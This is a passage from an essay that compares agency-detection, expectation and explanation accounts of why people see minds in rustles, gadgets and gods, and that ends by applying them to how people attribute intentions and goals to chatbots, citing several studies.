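A person who sees only dots, but has heard that three displays in four contain a walker, can sensibly guess yes without having had an illusion. Szymanek and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have relied on the percentage instead of what they saw, particularly in the noisiest displays. They suggest adding a group that knows the true proportion is 50%, which would show whether the high expectation made people say yes more, the low one made them say yes less, or both. Researchers would also need to ask participants whether they had seen a walker or guessed, because the added group would not show this.

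The distinction matters because Andersen's claim concerns experience. In his account, a person consciously perceives the explanation that best combines prior probability and fit with the input. The same measured c could come from someone who sees walkers that are absent or from someone who guesses that they are present, just as a cautious act could come from an accurate belief or a distorted one.

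Other experiments show more directly that expectation can change what people see. In binocular rivalry, each eye is shown a different picture, and the viewer sees one and then the other instead of a mixture. Rachel Denison and colleagues showed people a series of images before a rival pair. When one picture in the pair fit the series, people were more likely to see it first. Gary Lupyan and Emily Ward used a related method to keep people from consciously seeing a picture shown to one eye, and found that hearing the word for the pictured object could make it visible.

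Neither effect is specific to agents, and Andersen sees this as a strength of his account. The same reasoning covers patients of Reiki healers, who expect hands near the skin to produce a sensation and feel tingling when the healer holds her hands above them without touching. But a general effect of expectation cannot explain why so many religious experiences are of agents. To explain that, Andersen relies on the expectations that religions supply.

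### Comparing believers with sceptics

If false detections lead to supernatural beliefs, people who make more of them should, other things being equal, believe more. Two studies from 2013 seemed to support this. Riekki, Lindeman and colleagues asked people to detect human-like faces in pictures of objects and scenery, and both paranormal and religious believers gave more false alarms than sceptics. Michiel van Elk used a moving-dot task like the one described above. Paranormal believers were more likely than sceptics to report a walker at low and moderate noise, but the difference disappeared at high noise.

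Both tasks asked for yes-or-no answers, so they couldn't distinguish a tendency to see agents from a tendency to say yes to everything. Van Elk (2015), in *Perceptual Biases in Relation to Paranormal and Conspiracy Beliefs*, separated the two by asking 55 visitors to Dutch paranormal fairs to sort 240 noisy pictures into faces and houses, with equal numbers of each. A general habit of saying yes can't affect this task, because neither answer means yes.

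Participants sorted 70% of the faces and 79% of the houses correctly. If a face counts as the signal, these averages give a c of about +0.14, a slight bias towards answering "house". This bias came from the half of the participants with weaker paranormal beliefs, who often took faces for houses when at least half of a picture was noise. Those with stronger beliefs showed no bias. Van Elk suggests that the earlier differences may therefore reflect a tendency to answer yes.

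The study is small, and the "sceptics" were people who had chosen to attend a paranormal fair. The difference between the two halves remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons only at the highest noise level. Some participants may also have answered "house" whenever they could not find eyes or a mouth, which would make them look biased against faces. Even so, a person who readily sees agents by default should have answered "face" more often as the pictures became harder to read, and the group averages show no such increase.

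In 2016 van Elk and colleagues published five experiments, some with dot walkers and some with faces and houses, in which they first prompted participants to think about either humans or supernatural agents. Thinking about humans made people detect agents more readily, but thinking about supernatural agents did not. More religious participants differed from less religious ones in three of the five experiments. Again, participants did not generally shift towards reporting agents as noise increased. In their 2026 experiment on expectation, Szymanek and colleagues also measured supernatural belief, which explained less than 1% of the differences in c.

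Guthrie objects that none of the studies Andersen cites was designed to test whether agents are the default in perception. Andersen replies that a study's purpose does not matter if its results would have shown such a default anyway. Andersen is right about the face and house task, which compares an agent with something else under equal conditions. Guthrie's objection is stronger against the yes-or-no studies, because most of them compared one group of people with another.

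### Does believing cause detecting?

Even a reliable correlation between belief and false detection would not show which causes the other. People may come to believe in ghosts because they often sense someone in an empty room, or they may sense someone because they believe in ghosts. A third factor could also produce both. Van Elk's believers, for instance, were less educated than his sceptics. Belief still predicted how accurately people sorted the noisiest faces when he controlled for education, age and sex.

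Experiments that randomly assign expectations show that what people believe about their surroundings can increase false detections. None of the studies that Andersen, van Elk and Szymanek discuss tests the opposite effect by giving one randomly chosen group more false detections and then checking whether its members become more inclined to believe in spirits. A researcher could do this with the inert helmet by giving half the participants a convincing sense of a presence and measuring belief some months later, though turning people into believers would raise ethical problems.

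The weak correlations are a problem for a theory in which a sensitive detection device produces believers. Andersen's model doesn't predict a strong correlation in these tasks, since believing that ghosts haunt old houses is no reason to expect a pedestrian among white dots on a computer screen, so the null results don't confirm his model either. A fairer test would show believers and sceptics an ambiguous scene in a place where only the believers expect an agent, such as a house said to be haunted.

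In *Seeking the Supernatural*, Van Leeuwen and van Elk develop the idea that belief comes first. They distinguish general religious beliefs, such as that God exists, from personal ones, which refer to the believer or the believer's own place and time, such as that God visited me in hospital. People learn most of their general beliefs from the surrounding culture. These beliefs lead them to seek out situations that produce a feeling of presence or a sense that someone is acting, because such experiences allow them to form personal beliefs.

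Someone who has learned that Mary listens to prayers might kneel before her statue in a dimly lit cathedral. She feels that somebody is there and, drawing on what she already believes, concludes that Mary cares for her. She already had the idea of Mary, and the false detection gives her a relationship to Mary. Barrett and Lanman had already said that beliefs and detections reinforce each other. Van Leeuwen and van Elk think Barrett and Lanman's account leaves unclear how a general belief leads to a particular experience, and they propose that believers seek out such experiences.

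This could also explain why believers hardly differ from others in the laboratory. Suppose two people each sense a presence on one in fifty evenings in a quiet, dark chapel. One goes every week and the other once a year. Over ten years, the first can expect about ten such experiences and the second will probably have none, although their senses and criteria are identical. If religious experiences accumulate this way, researchers should measure how often people visit such places as well as how readily they see walkers among dots.

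Andersen describes religious practices that limit what people can sense while religious teaching leads them to expect a particular being. Prayer and meditation usually involve closed eyes and quiet surroundings, and some rituals take place at night or in seclusion. He also cites a study by the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann and her colleagues of evangelical Christians, whose belief in God clearly came before they learned to recognise his presence. More experienced believers guided them through repeated attempts to interpret their bodily sensations, and in time they could feel the presence without guidance.

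Seeking religious experiences doesn't explain all of them. In their commentary on Andersen's article, Granqvist and Frances Nkara point out that people interpret some experiences religiously because they did not expect them. One example is a mystical experience in which the sense of self dissolves, which is more likely when the person's state of mind doesn't match the setting. Andersen accepts the point but considers it a separate matter, because his article is about how false perceptions arise, not how people interpret them afterwards. This reply protects his model but narrows it, since it leaves many religious experiences to the study of interpretation.

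### Why believers do not learn better

Sasaki and Cohen argue that a truly Bayesian mind should stop seeing ghosts, because after a lifetime without meeting one it should have concluded that there are none. They take the persistence of false detections as a sign of built-in knowledge about agents that resists correction. Andersen answers that people rarely discover their mistakes, because they make them where their senses are too unreliable to reveal them.

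Suppose a house creaks on 10% of nights if it has a ghost and on 5% if it does not. A quiet night is almost equally likely either way, so it reduces the odds of a ghost by only about 5%. One creak doubles the odds, which undoes about 13 quiet nights. In a house without a ghost, 20 nights bring one creak on average, and the odds fall by about 28%. A careful Bayesian would therefore learn very slowly but still end up a sceptic, given enough nights.

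Andersen makes the stronger claim that believers may become more prone to such mistakes, because each false perception strengthens the expectation that caused it. This requires the believer to give his experience more weight than it deserves. Suppose he hears a creak as footsteps because he expects a ghost, and then treats the footsteps as evidence that makes a ghost ten times as likely. Over the same 20 nights, the odds he gives to a ghost more than triple. He has used his expectation twice, once to turn the creak into footsteps and again when he counts the footsteps as independent support. People may well do this, but it is an error of reasoning and doesn't follow from the idea that perception approximates Bayes' rule.

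The same calculation requires a starting probability of a ghost, which raises Guthrie's regress again. People who live among lions have good reason to expect them in the dark, so expectation can explain why someone first mistook the wind for a lion, but not why anyone first concluded that the lion was a spirit.

Willard's point that such a process would support any belief, not just beliefs about agents, applies here too. She notes that an unexpected noise makes people in the Canadian wilderness think of a bear, and should make people on a snowy mountainside think of an avalanche. She traces the agents in religion to people's wish to explain events by mental states, which they can do without first seeing or hearing anything.

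### Unequal costs as a prior

Several commentators on Andersen's article suggest that some expectations may come from natural selection rather than experience. If so, the difference in harm between false detections and missed agents could influence detection by shaping people's prior probabilities.

The mathematics allows this. If a person's starting odds of an agent are b times too high, the best criterion for equal costs becomes

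c = (ln[(1 − p)/p] − ln b)/d′.

Setting b equal to C_M/C_FA gives the same criterion as estimating the odds correctly and taking account of the costs when acting. The walker who overestimated the odds of an animal by a factor of 100 had a prior biased in this way. Unlike caution, this bias would produce the false beliefs that the explanation of religion requires.

In Andersen's model, a prior is an estimate of how likely something is, regardless of the consequences of missing it. Guthrie holds that people perceive "what matters most", whether or not it is most likely. A prior inflated by the consequences of missing something would be a compromise between these positions, because people would overestimate the probability of important things.

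Asprem, a scholar of religion, argues that some expectations must be inherited, as do Maij and van Elk. If people only wanted to avoid surprise, they could sit in a dark, quiet room where nothing unexpected happens. They don't, so they presumably come into the world expecting light, sound and food. Maij and van Elk add that people learn to fear animals and heights more easily than cars or handguns, and that young children in cities fear monsters with claws before they fear urban dangers. These are arguments for some inherited priors, but the first doesn't concern agents, and neither does the fear of heights.

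Andersen accepts that inherited priors are possible, but he thinks a few for particular dangerous animals would fall well short of a general preference for agents. He also points out that some of the evidence may not separate how old a danger is in evolutionary terms from how frightening the pictures of it look. Priors can differ between species, as his comparison of people with chickens illustrates. Both assume that light comes from above, but chickens raised in cages lit from below remain confused, while people quickly adjust. He argues that agents are easy to learn about anyway, because they move in ways that other objects do not.

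An adjustable prior is harder to detect than a rigid one, but it should have lowered the response criterion, c, further as noise increased in the 2026 experiment. Instead c rose, though a habit of answering no when nothing is clearly visible could have outweighed the prior's effect.

A defender of Andersen's model could make the prior too rigid for instructions or experience to change. Granqvist and Nkara observe that this would turn the model into a mathematical translation of the old detection device, with the same predictions and the same lack of evidence. A more promising proposal, which the foggy forest study mentions, is a prior that raises the odds of an agent only when the agent would be dangerous. The size of the bias would then depend on the cost of a miss, as error management theory requires, and the model would predict the effect of threat that the study looked for.

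## Attributing minds in order to explain

Willard and Russell-Wilks propose that people attribute minds to things when something important happens and they know of no simpler cause. They leave perception out of their explanation because a sensitive detector and an expectation of meeting agents both rely on sights and sounds, so neither explains well why a farmer blames a god for a drought.

Their theory starts from curiosity. People would rather have a poor explanation of an important event than none. When they know little about its physical causes, they turn to the causes they know best, which are thoughts and wishes. So they explain a storm as the anger of the weather, or of someone who controls it. This explanation also gives them a way to respond, since they know how to calm an angry person. They must then work out what pleases the being behind the storm, and later generations add to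 the answer.

Some of the resulting customs may be useful. People who blame a disease on a spirit might wonder why it spares certain houses and decide that it dislikes dirt. If they clean their homes and fewer people fall ill, they will take this as evidence that the spirit exists.

The theory also accounts for the decline of religious explanations where science offers alternatives. Willard and Russell-Wilks cite research on Chinese rainmaking rituals, which people gave up because they had learned a different account of rain, not because anyone had shown that the rituals failed. An inherited tendency to detect agents would not by itself explain this change, since it should be just as strong in people who have learned the scientific account.

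### Fleeing takes no theory of mind

Willard and Russell-Wilks argue that if the purpose of over-detecting agents is to escape them, attributing mental states is an unnecessary step: "you should just be fleeing". At most, the walker needs to recognise that the animal is hunting him, and many animals can recognise such a goal without any idea of what another creature believes.

Reasoning about beliefs takes more attention. Someone who becomes absorbed in what a conversation partner thinks of him loses track of the conversation. Willard and Russell-Wilks conclude that over-detecting agents would do little harm only if people did not go on to wonder about those agents' minds.

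If attributing more of a mind to each rustle makes false alarms more costly, the walker should react to fewer gusts. For example, if thinking about the animal's thoughts raised the cost of each false alarm from 1 to 3, his best criterion would move from −1.6 to about −0.9, and he should react to 55% of gusts instead of 80%.

This argument counts against a device that attributes a full mind at the moment of danger. The walker could still attribute one on reflection, once he is safe and distraction does little harm. But he would then be trying to explain what happened, which is the process that Willard and Russell-Wilks propose.

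### Knowledge, control and loneliness

Willard and Russell-Wilks take much of their evidence from psychologists who study why people see humanlike minds in some things more than others. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, explain this variation with three factors.

One factor that leads people to attribute minds is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply. People know themselves better than they know anything else, so they use themselves as a model for unfamiliar things, especially things that look or move like people. Children do this more than adults because they learn about themselves before they learn about other kinds of creature. Another factor is the wish to understand, predict and influence one's surroundings, which psychologists call effectance motivation. The third is loneliness. In experiments by Epley and his colleagues, people who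 had been made to feel lonely described their pets as more humanlike and reported more belief in supernatural agents such as God.

Willard and Russell-Wilks think that the first two factors matter most for religion. The second implies that something in plain view should seem more like a mind when people can't predict it, which does not follow from a fixed bias or from expectation.

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, tested this with 32 people, who each read descriptions of 30 robotic gadgets, 15 predictable and 15 unpredictable. One gadget was an alarm clock that looked like a furry animal. In the predictable version, the owner could program it either to run away or to jump on him when he pressed the snooze button. In the unpredictable version, it did one or the other. The researchers swapped the versions between two groups, so every gadget appeared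 in both forms.

Participants rated how much each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7. The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69 (p = .002). Participants also found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so they did not simply rate these gadgets higher on everything.

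The effect is reliable but small, and both averages are close to "not at all". People also say that a machine has a mind of its own when they only mean that it doesn't do what they want. The researchers had asked for literal answers, and they then scanned 23 other people's brains during a similar task. Unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in a region at the front of the brain that is active when people think about other minds, but that also responds to rewards and failed predictions. Maij, van Harreveld and colleagues (2017), in *Mentalizing skills do not differentiate believers from non-believers*, warn against inferring from activity in such regions that people are mentalizing, or reasoning about a mind.

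Waytz and colleagues ran a further experiment in which the robot's behaviour stayed the same and only the viewers' motivation varied. Sixty-three people watched six videos of a robot, each of which stopped before the end of an action. Half of them had to predict what the robot would do next and earned a dollar for every correct answer. This group rated the robot's mind at 2.20 on the same scale, compared with 1.65 in the other group. This is better evidence that wanting to predict something leads people to attribute a mind to it. However, the motivated group also rated the robot slightly higher on qualities unrelated to mind, mainly efficiency (5.00 against 4.38, p = .058), and the researchers could not show that the effect on mind was larger than the effect on these other qualities.

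Attributing a mind also seems to satisfy the wish to understand. In one study, 42 people described a puppy, a robot, an alarm clock and moving shapes, some as if they were human and the others objectively. They felt better able to understand and predict the ones they had described as if they were human. The study did not test whether their predictions were any better.

### Reading behaviour as intended

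Another way to revise the hyperactive device is to keep the bias but apply it to intentions instead of agents. Lisdorf (2007), in *What's HIDD'n in the HADD?*, argues that a device for detecting agents doesn't fit the neural evidence, and proposes a simpler explanation, that people are sensitive to intentions. Such a bias could mislead people even when they are certain what they are looking at.

In *It's no accident*, Rosset (2008) reports evidence for such a bias in judgements about people. Participants read sentences such as "He set the house on fire" and decided whether the person had acted on purpose or by accident. The half who had to answer quickly chose "on purpose" significantly more often. Rosset's explanation is that people at first take every action to be intended and need time to correct this.

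In another of her studies, one group judged whether the actions in 12 sentences were intentional, and a second group judged whether they were pleasant. The first group later remembered more of the unintentional actions. People tend to remember what they have thought about harder, so this result fits her view if recognising an accident takes extra thought.

But a default can be accurate. If four in five of the things people do are deliberate, someone with no time to think will be right 80% of the time by always answering "on purpose". Showing over-attribution requires cases where the truth is known, and nobody knows whether the man in the sentence meant to burn the house down. The sentences also describe people, who do have intentions, so the results don't show that anyone applies the same default to storms.

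The speed of these judgements seems to contradict Willard and Russell-Wilks. In their theory, attributing a mind takes effort and isn't automatic, whereas in Rosset's, withdrawing an intention takes effort. Willard and Russell-Wilks add to the difficulty by citing evidence that adults fall back on explaining things by purposes when distraction or illness stops them from overriding the habit. According to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an article about Epley's research, people also apply their knowledge of humans to other things automatically.

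Both may be right about different judgements. Deciding that someone meant to do something takes little reasoning, but deciding that a god withheld rain because the village neglected his shrine requires an account of what he knows, wants and resents. If the first judgement is quick and the second slow, Willard and Russell-Wilks are describing how people build on a quick attribution, and their claim that the whole process is effortful goes too far.

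An experiment could check this by asking some people to explain strange events while remembering a long number. They should mention minds less often than undistracted participants if attributing a mind takes effort, and more often if it is the default.

### When accepting false causes pays

Dropping perception doesn't remove unequal costs from the argument, because people can also make two kinds of error about causes. They can accept a cause that isn't real or miss one that is. Foster and Kokko (2008), in *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour*, ask when natural selection favours treating one event as the cause of another. Let p be the probability that the link is real, b the benefit of acting on a real link, and c the cost of acting. (This c is a cost, not the criterion.) Acting pays when

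p × b > c.

This is the walker's rule in another form. Acting on a false link wastes c and ignoring a real one forgoes b − c, so the earlier threshold, C_FA/(C_FA + C_M), becomes c/b.

Suppose a man falls ill after eating a new kind of berry. If he avoids the berry, he loses food worth 1, but he also avoids harm worth 50 if it is poisonous. He should therefore avoid it if the chance that it made him ill is above 2%. Over a hundred such illnesses, of which the food really caused four, he loses 100 by avoiding every suspect food and avoids harm worth 200. He is wrong 96 times but gains 100 overall. If the food had caused only one of the illnesses, he would lose 50 overall by the same policy, and would do better to ignore the coincidences.

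So far he acts only on links that might be real. Foster and Kokko also show that selection can favour acting on links that are never real, if the creature can't tell them from links that might be. Suppose the man also falls ill 50 times after neglecting a shrine, and each time gives up 1 to make an offering. The offerings never help. In total he gives up 150 to save 200, so he is still better off than someone who ignores all coincidences. But someone who could tell the food links from the shrine links would save the extra 50.

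| Policy | Cost | Saving | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every coincidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act on all of them, offerings cost 1 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| Act on all of them, offerings cost 5 | 350 | 200 | −150 |
| Act on suspect foods only | 100 | 200 | 100 |

In this example, the superstition survives only while the offerings are a small burden. In the societies discussed in *The Agential View of Misfortune* (Planer and Sterelny 2024), beliefs about hidden agents are often harmful. The anthropologist Bruce Knauft estimated that about a third of adult deaths among the Gebusi of New Guinea were violent, and that somewhat more than half of these followed accusations of sorcery, which amounts to at least one adult death in six. Planer and Sterelny argue that a harmful side effect of a useful mechanism should persist only if no minor change could remove it, because selection would otherwise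 have removed it.

Planer and Sterelny also doubt that unfounded suspicion was ever the less harmful error. From the Middle Pleistocene onwards, humans were mostly predators, and missing an opportunity to hunt was a serious loss. Foragers lived close together and could hardly keep secrets, so they had less need to guess at hidden plots, and an unjust accusation could lose them an ally. These arguments concern the distant past, and Planer and Sterelny acknowledge that their picture of peaceful forager life is now controversial. But the arguments show that claims about which error was more harmful need evidence, whether the judgement is about causes or about rustling grass.

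People do respond to such payoffs. *When is a causal illusion an illusion?*, which applies signal detection theory to judgements of cause, describes experiments in which participants reported more causal links when correctly reporting a link earned more points than correctly reporting that there was none. A sensible person would do this whatever they believed, so the experiments show that people adjust to the consequences of error, not that they inherited a bias. Like the walker who steps back just in case, a person can make an offering without being convinced that anyone receives it.

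### Why should the explanation be a mind?

Foster and Kokko's condition produces superstition in general, including habits that involve no hidden agent, such as avoiding a berry or refusing to walk under a ladder. Willard and Russell-Wilks note that some religions explain fortune and misfortune by karma, which isn't an agent either. Something else must explain why people so often attribute events to a mind.

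People may explain things by attributing minds because intentional behaviour is familiar to them. Kelemen (1999) discusses why young children think that all kinds of natural things exist for a purpose. One proposal is that children understand intentional behaviour early and, when they have no other explanation, treat objects as if someone had made them. A rival proposal is that thinking in terms of purposes is a basic part of the mind, in which case a child could think that rocks are for something without supposing that anyone made them.

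People also attribute events to minds because minds might be influenced. They can do nothing about a drought whose cause they don't understand, but if they attribute it to a rain god, they can plead with the god. In Foster and Kokko's terms, an explanation has a possible benefit to weigh against its drawbacks only if it suggests an action. This favours causes that people can act on, including minds. It equally favours mindless causes such as a poisonous berry, so familiarity must explain why people favour minds in particular.

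Planer and Sterelny have a stronger objection to the claim that people turn to minds because they lack a simpler cause. In many of the societies they describe, people blame sorcerers even for accidents whose physical causes they understand. For example, they know that a snake's venom can kill, but they still ask why the snake was on the path just as the victim walked by, and answer that someone sent it.

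Willard and Russell-Wilks use a similar case as evidence for their theory. When a granary collapsed on some people among the Azande of central Africa, the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard explained that termites had eaten the supports. The Azande already knew that, but they blamed witchcraft because termites didn't explain why the granary fell on those people at that time. So a physical explanation can leave open a question that people answer by attributing the event to a mind.

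This reply saves the theory but makes it harder to test. Every event leaves some such question open, since any snake could have been on another path. People who accept that some deaths are just bad luck face the same coincidence as the Azande and don't look for a culprit. The theory needs a way to predict when people will demand an explanation before anyone has offered one. An event's importance helps predict this, because death and illness matter to everybody, but it doesn't explain why people differ so much in what they attribute to chance. Willard and Russell-Wilks would presumably answer that culture teaches people which questions deserve an answer.

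### Ability to reason about minds

If people believe in gods because they reason about minds, one might expect people who are better at it to believe more. Several researchers have predicted this, and some have also predicted that autistic people would be less religious, since on one common view they find other minds harder to read.

The largest test, by Maij and colleagues, found almost no link between autistic traits and religiosity. They gave a 50-item questionnaire on traits associated with autism to 65,561 readers of a Dutch science magazine's website, and included about 49,000 of them in the main analysis. After adjusting for age, sex and education, they found that each extra point on the four-point scale was associated with 0.96 times the odds of being religious (95% interval 0.92 to 1.01). In smaller samples, a questionnaire on empathy predicted religiosity no better.

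Upbringing mattered much more. People were more likely to believe if, as children, they had seen adults act on their faith, for example by praying every evening and going to church every week.

These questionnaires measure the ability to understand minds only indirectly, and many people took the Dutch survey to find out how autistic they were. Still, such a large sample would have revealed even a modest relationship with the traits the survey did measure.

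Willard and Russell-Wilks reply that the weak correlation doesn't count against their theory, because the ability to understand minds is different from the tendency to attribute them to non-human things. Someone may be excellent at reading faces without ever supposing that the sea has moods. They say that people who more readily attribute minds to non-human things are also more likely to believe in supernatural beings, which is the relationship the theory requires. But asking people whether the weather has intentions is close to asking them about supernatural beings directly, so some of that correlation may come from the similarity of the questions.

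A tendency to accept false causes is less closely related to religion, but it also seems to go with belief. *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information* reports that paranormal believers developed more causal illusions in the laboratory than nonbelievers. As with false detections, this doesn't show whether the tendency leads to the beliefs or results from them.

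### Where the accounts differ

A fixed bias, expectation and the need for an explanation lead to different predictions about the same situations. The table compares them.

| Situation | Fixed bias towards agents | Expectation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ambiguous:** a faint rustle that could be anything | People report agents more readily than other things that are equally hard to hear | They report agents more readily only if they already thought an agent likely | No effect, unless the rustle matters to them and the obvious causes fail |
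| **Threatening:** something harmful or frightening happens | More false detections for Barrett and Atran, no change for Guthrie | More false detections if the danger makes an agent seem likelier | People look for a motive if the harm matters and has no clear cause |
| **Expected:** people have been led to expect an agent | False detections are common with or without the expectation | False detections rise, most of all when the evidence is poor | Behaviour that fits what people expected needs little explaining |
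| **Unexplained:** a gadget in plain view behaves erratically | No prediction, because nobody doubts what is there | Depends on what people believe about such gadgets | People credit it with more of a mind, and with less once they learn a simpler cause |

In the experiments with moving dots, which covered ambiguous and expected cases, a fixed bias explained the results poorly and expectation explained them better. The gadget experiments dealt with unexplained behaviour, and their results support the idea that people attribute minds because they need an explanation. For threatening events, Waytz and colleagues describe experiments in which people were more likely to think that an intentional agent had caused an event if it was bad or unexpected. This fits the idea that people search for motives, and it also fits error management theory if overlooking a deliberate attack did more harm than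 resenting someone for an accident.

Both accounts could be true, since people can expect an animal in the grass and also look for a motive behind a drought. But only the explanation account predicts that people will attribute a mind less when they are given a simpler cause, and the gadget experiments didn't test this. Researchers could test it by adding a third description of the same 30 gadgets. The alarm clock, for example, would be just as unpredictable, but participants would learn that a chip chooses at random between running and jumping. If the rating then fell from about 2.0 to about 1.7, the lack of an explanation would account for the difference. If it stayed at 2.0, unpredictability would be enough by itself, and the explanation account would lose some of its best experimental support.

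## Whether evolved agency detection explains attributions of purpose to AI

Some people apologise to a chatbot for giving it unclear instructions, and some feel reassured when it "listens". The chatbot is a large language model, a program trained on text to produce fluent replies. Users already know it is there, as they do with the furry alarm clock, so the only open questions are whether it has a mind and what, if anything, it wants. Several recent authors nevertheless trace these reactions to a tendency, evolved in our ancestors, to detect agents behind sounds such as rustles in the grass.

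### Authors who cite the hypothesis

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025) suggest that hyperactive agency detection helps to explain why students see a mind in a chatbot and trust its mistakes. They collected no data on this and rely on experiments about other things. In one, people told that images of pure noise might contain letters or faces reported seeing them more than a third of the time. Letters aren't agents, so this is evidence for the power of suggestion, not for a special readiness to see agents.

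Reinecke and colleagues' main laboratory evidence is a 2019 virtual reality study by Andersen, Pfeiffer and colleagues. Participants were told that their chance of meeting a being in a virtual forest was either 95% or 5%, and this affected whether they sensed one more than mist in the forest did. Reinecke and colleagues compare the mist to society's uncertainty about AI, since people still disagree about whether language models are tools or agents. They suggest that expectation also misled Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. He asked it questions that assumed it was sentient, and it gave answers that fit the assumption.

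This evidence supports Andersen's expectation-based explanation better than the agency detection device that Reinecke and colleagues name. They also don't discuss the experiments in which people leaned towards answering that no agent was there.

Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, thinks a misfiring agency detector is an incomplete explanation. She accepts that missing an agent did our ancestors more harm than imagining one. But in her view, a misfire explains only why people react to a chatbot immediately, not why they still react after accepting that it has no inner life, or why the reaction grows as the systems improve.

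Her own explanation is that, until recently, anything that could hold a conversation was a living body that could starve or die. Puppets and recorded voices are only partial exceptions, because a person moved the puppet or spoke the words. So the human mind came to treat fluent, responsive talk as a sign of an agent. Learning that a language model isn't a living body changes what people say they believe, but they still react to it as an agent.

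If Macrine is right, unequal costs are hardly needed to explain why people see minds in chatbots. Suppose someone starts with odds of 10 to 1 against a mind, and thinks a fluent reply is 10,000 times as likely to come from something with a mind as from something without one. After the reply, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favor of a mind, or 99.9%. A bias that multiplied those odds by 100 would raise the probability to 99.999%, without changing what the person does. The bias matters to the walker because a rustle is weak evidence, whereas a conversation used to be extremely strong evidence. People who see a mind in a chatbot may just be drawing a conclusion that was right for every speaker their ancestors met.

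It is also hard to tell whether people inherited this inference or learned it. Today's adults grew up among speakers who had minds, and that experience alone could have taught them to expect a mind behind fluent words. Children who talk to chatbots from an early age might show which explanation is right. If they come to make the inference less readily than their parents do, learning probably matters more than Macrine allows.

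Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review explanations of why people see human qualities in AI. They repeat the argument that false alarms do less harm than misses and mention Lisdorf's version about intentions, but test neither. They also coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind that people can get from coherent, responsive text, much as they see faces in clouds. The analogy fits a first impression better than a long relationship, because people recognize an illusory face as a mistake within a fraction of a second but may talk to a chatbot for months.

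None of these works tests whether an inherited bias makes people see purposes in AI. A journal's call for papers, *Stone Age Minds in the Age of AI*, invited contributions by February 2026 on questions including how people interpret artificial agents through evolved agency detection.

### What would count as a false alarm

The walker could have searched the grass to find out whether an animal was nearby, but philosophers disagree about whether language models have mental states. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which criticizes arguments that they have none, uses "inflationism" for the view that they have some. It also observes that commentators often argue about a single capacity or class of mental states instead of accepting or rejecting them all.

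Macrine thinks that language models can cause things to happen and solve problems in a goal-directed way, but that they don't maintain themselves and have only the goals that people give them. Freire and colleagues similarly propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that has some autonomy in pursuing goals set by people. They add that some attributions of mental states to such a system may be correct.

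Whether people look biased can depend on the standard used to judge their answers. Suppose volunteers read 100 conversations with chatbots and say in 60 cases that the chatbot intended something. If language models can't have intentions, all 60 answers are false alarms, and nobody can compute a hit rate, d′ or c because there are no cases in which the chatbot had a real intention.

Now suppose that something has an intention if others can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming it has one. This is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". If 50 of the conversations meet this standard, and 45 of the volunteers' 60 yes answers concern those conversations, their hit rate is 90% and their false-alarm rate 30%. That gives a d′ of 1.8 and a c of −0.38, so they judge fairly well and lean only moderately towards yes. Most of their yes answers would be correct under this standard,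 although all 60 would be errors under the other.

A narrower question avoids this problem. Nobody knows whether a chatbot truly wants to keep a user talking, but researchers can ask users whether its developers instructed it to. The developers know the answer, so researchers can score the responses without first settling what a mind is.

### Right about a goal, wrong about which

Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults talk to "Day", a companion chatbot they had built, for a total of about 75 hours over a month. Day had a goal for each conversation, which the researchers disclosed only in interviews at the end. One participant said it had "a mind of its own". When Day kept asking about someone's feelings, participants saw more intention in it and sometimes felt pushed. When it said it was bored and changed the subject, they thought it was deliberately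 taking over the conversation.

These participants were right that something was steering the conversation. But anyone who concluded that Day was really bored was wrong about the reason, because the researchers had written the strategy. The system does pursue a goal, but the observer names the wrong one, so this is misattribution rather than over-attribution. The table shows the difference for a chatbot that may or may not have an instruction to keep its user talking.

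| What is true | User says it has no aim | User says it wants to keep me talking | User says it wants to be my friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no such instruction, or any other aim | Correct rejection | Over-attribution | Over-attribution |
| It has an instruction to keep the user talking | Miss | Hit | Misattribution |

The study couldn't measure how often people over-attribute purpose, because Day had a hidden goal in every conversation. Researchers could remove the goal for half of the participants and ask everyone whether the chatbot had a hidden goal and, if so, what it was. Answers to the first question would give d′ and c, and answers to the second would show how often people who correctly detected a goal misidentified it.

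The error management argument predicts over-attribution but has no bearing on misattribution, where people attribute the wrong goal. Suppose a user's evidence supports a 50% chance that a chatbot has no goal, a 20% chance that its goal is to keep her talking and a 30% chance that its goal is to befriend her. A bias that multiplied the odds that it has a goal by ten would reduce the chance of no goal to 9% and raise the other two to 36% and 55%. She would then be confident that the chatbot has a goal, but she would still think it one and a half times as likely to be friendship as keeping her talking.

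People's habit of using themselves as a model for unfamiliar things better explains the wrong choice. Someone who has often been bored, and has never followed a conversation strategy that a researcher wrote, will naturally think of boredom first.

Error management could also explain which goals people attribute, if mistaking a hostile aim for a friendly one did more harm than the reverse. Haselton and Nettle suggested something similar about members of other groups. This argument predicts that people will suspect the worst of an unfamiliar speaker. But Reinecke and colleagues worry that students trust chatbots too much, and Macrine writes that humanlike cues make users lower their guard. A walker who detects a predator becomes more careful. If detecting an agent in a chatbot makes people less careful, the predator account doesn't explain that reaction, even if it explains some of the detections.

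### What changes users' answers

In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 American adults without expertise in computing to watch one of three videos about language models or none (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 2026). One video explained how the models produce text, another presented them as tools, and the third presented them as companions with agency and intentions. All three were under five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction and account of how the models learn from data. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities.

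| Capacities | Companion video | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering and reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, a group that includes intentions and beliefs | 2.15 | 1.62 |
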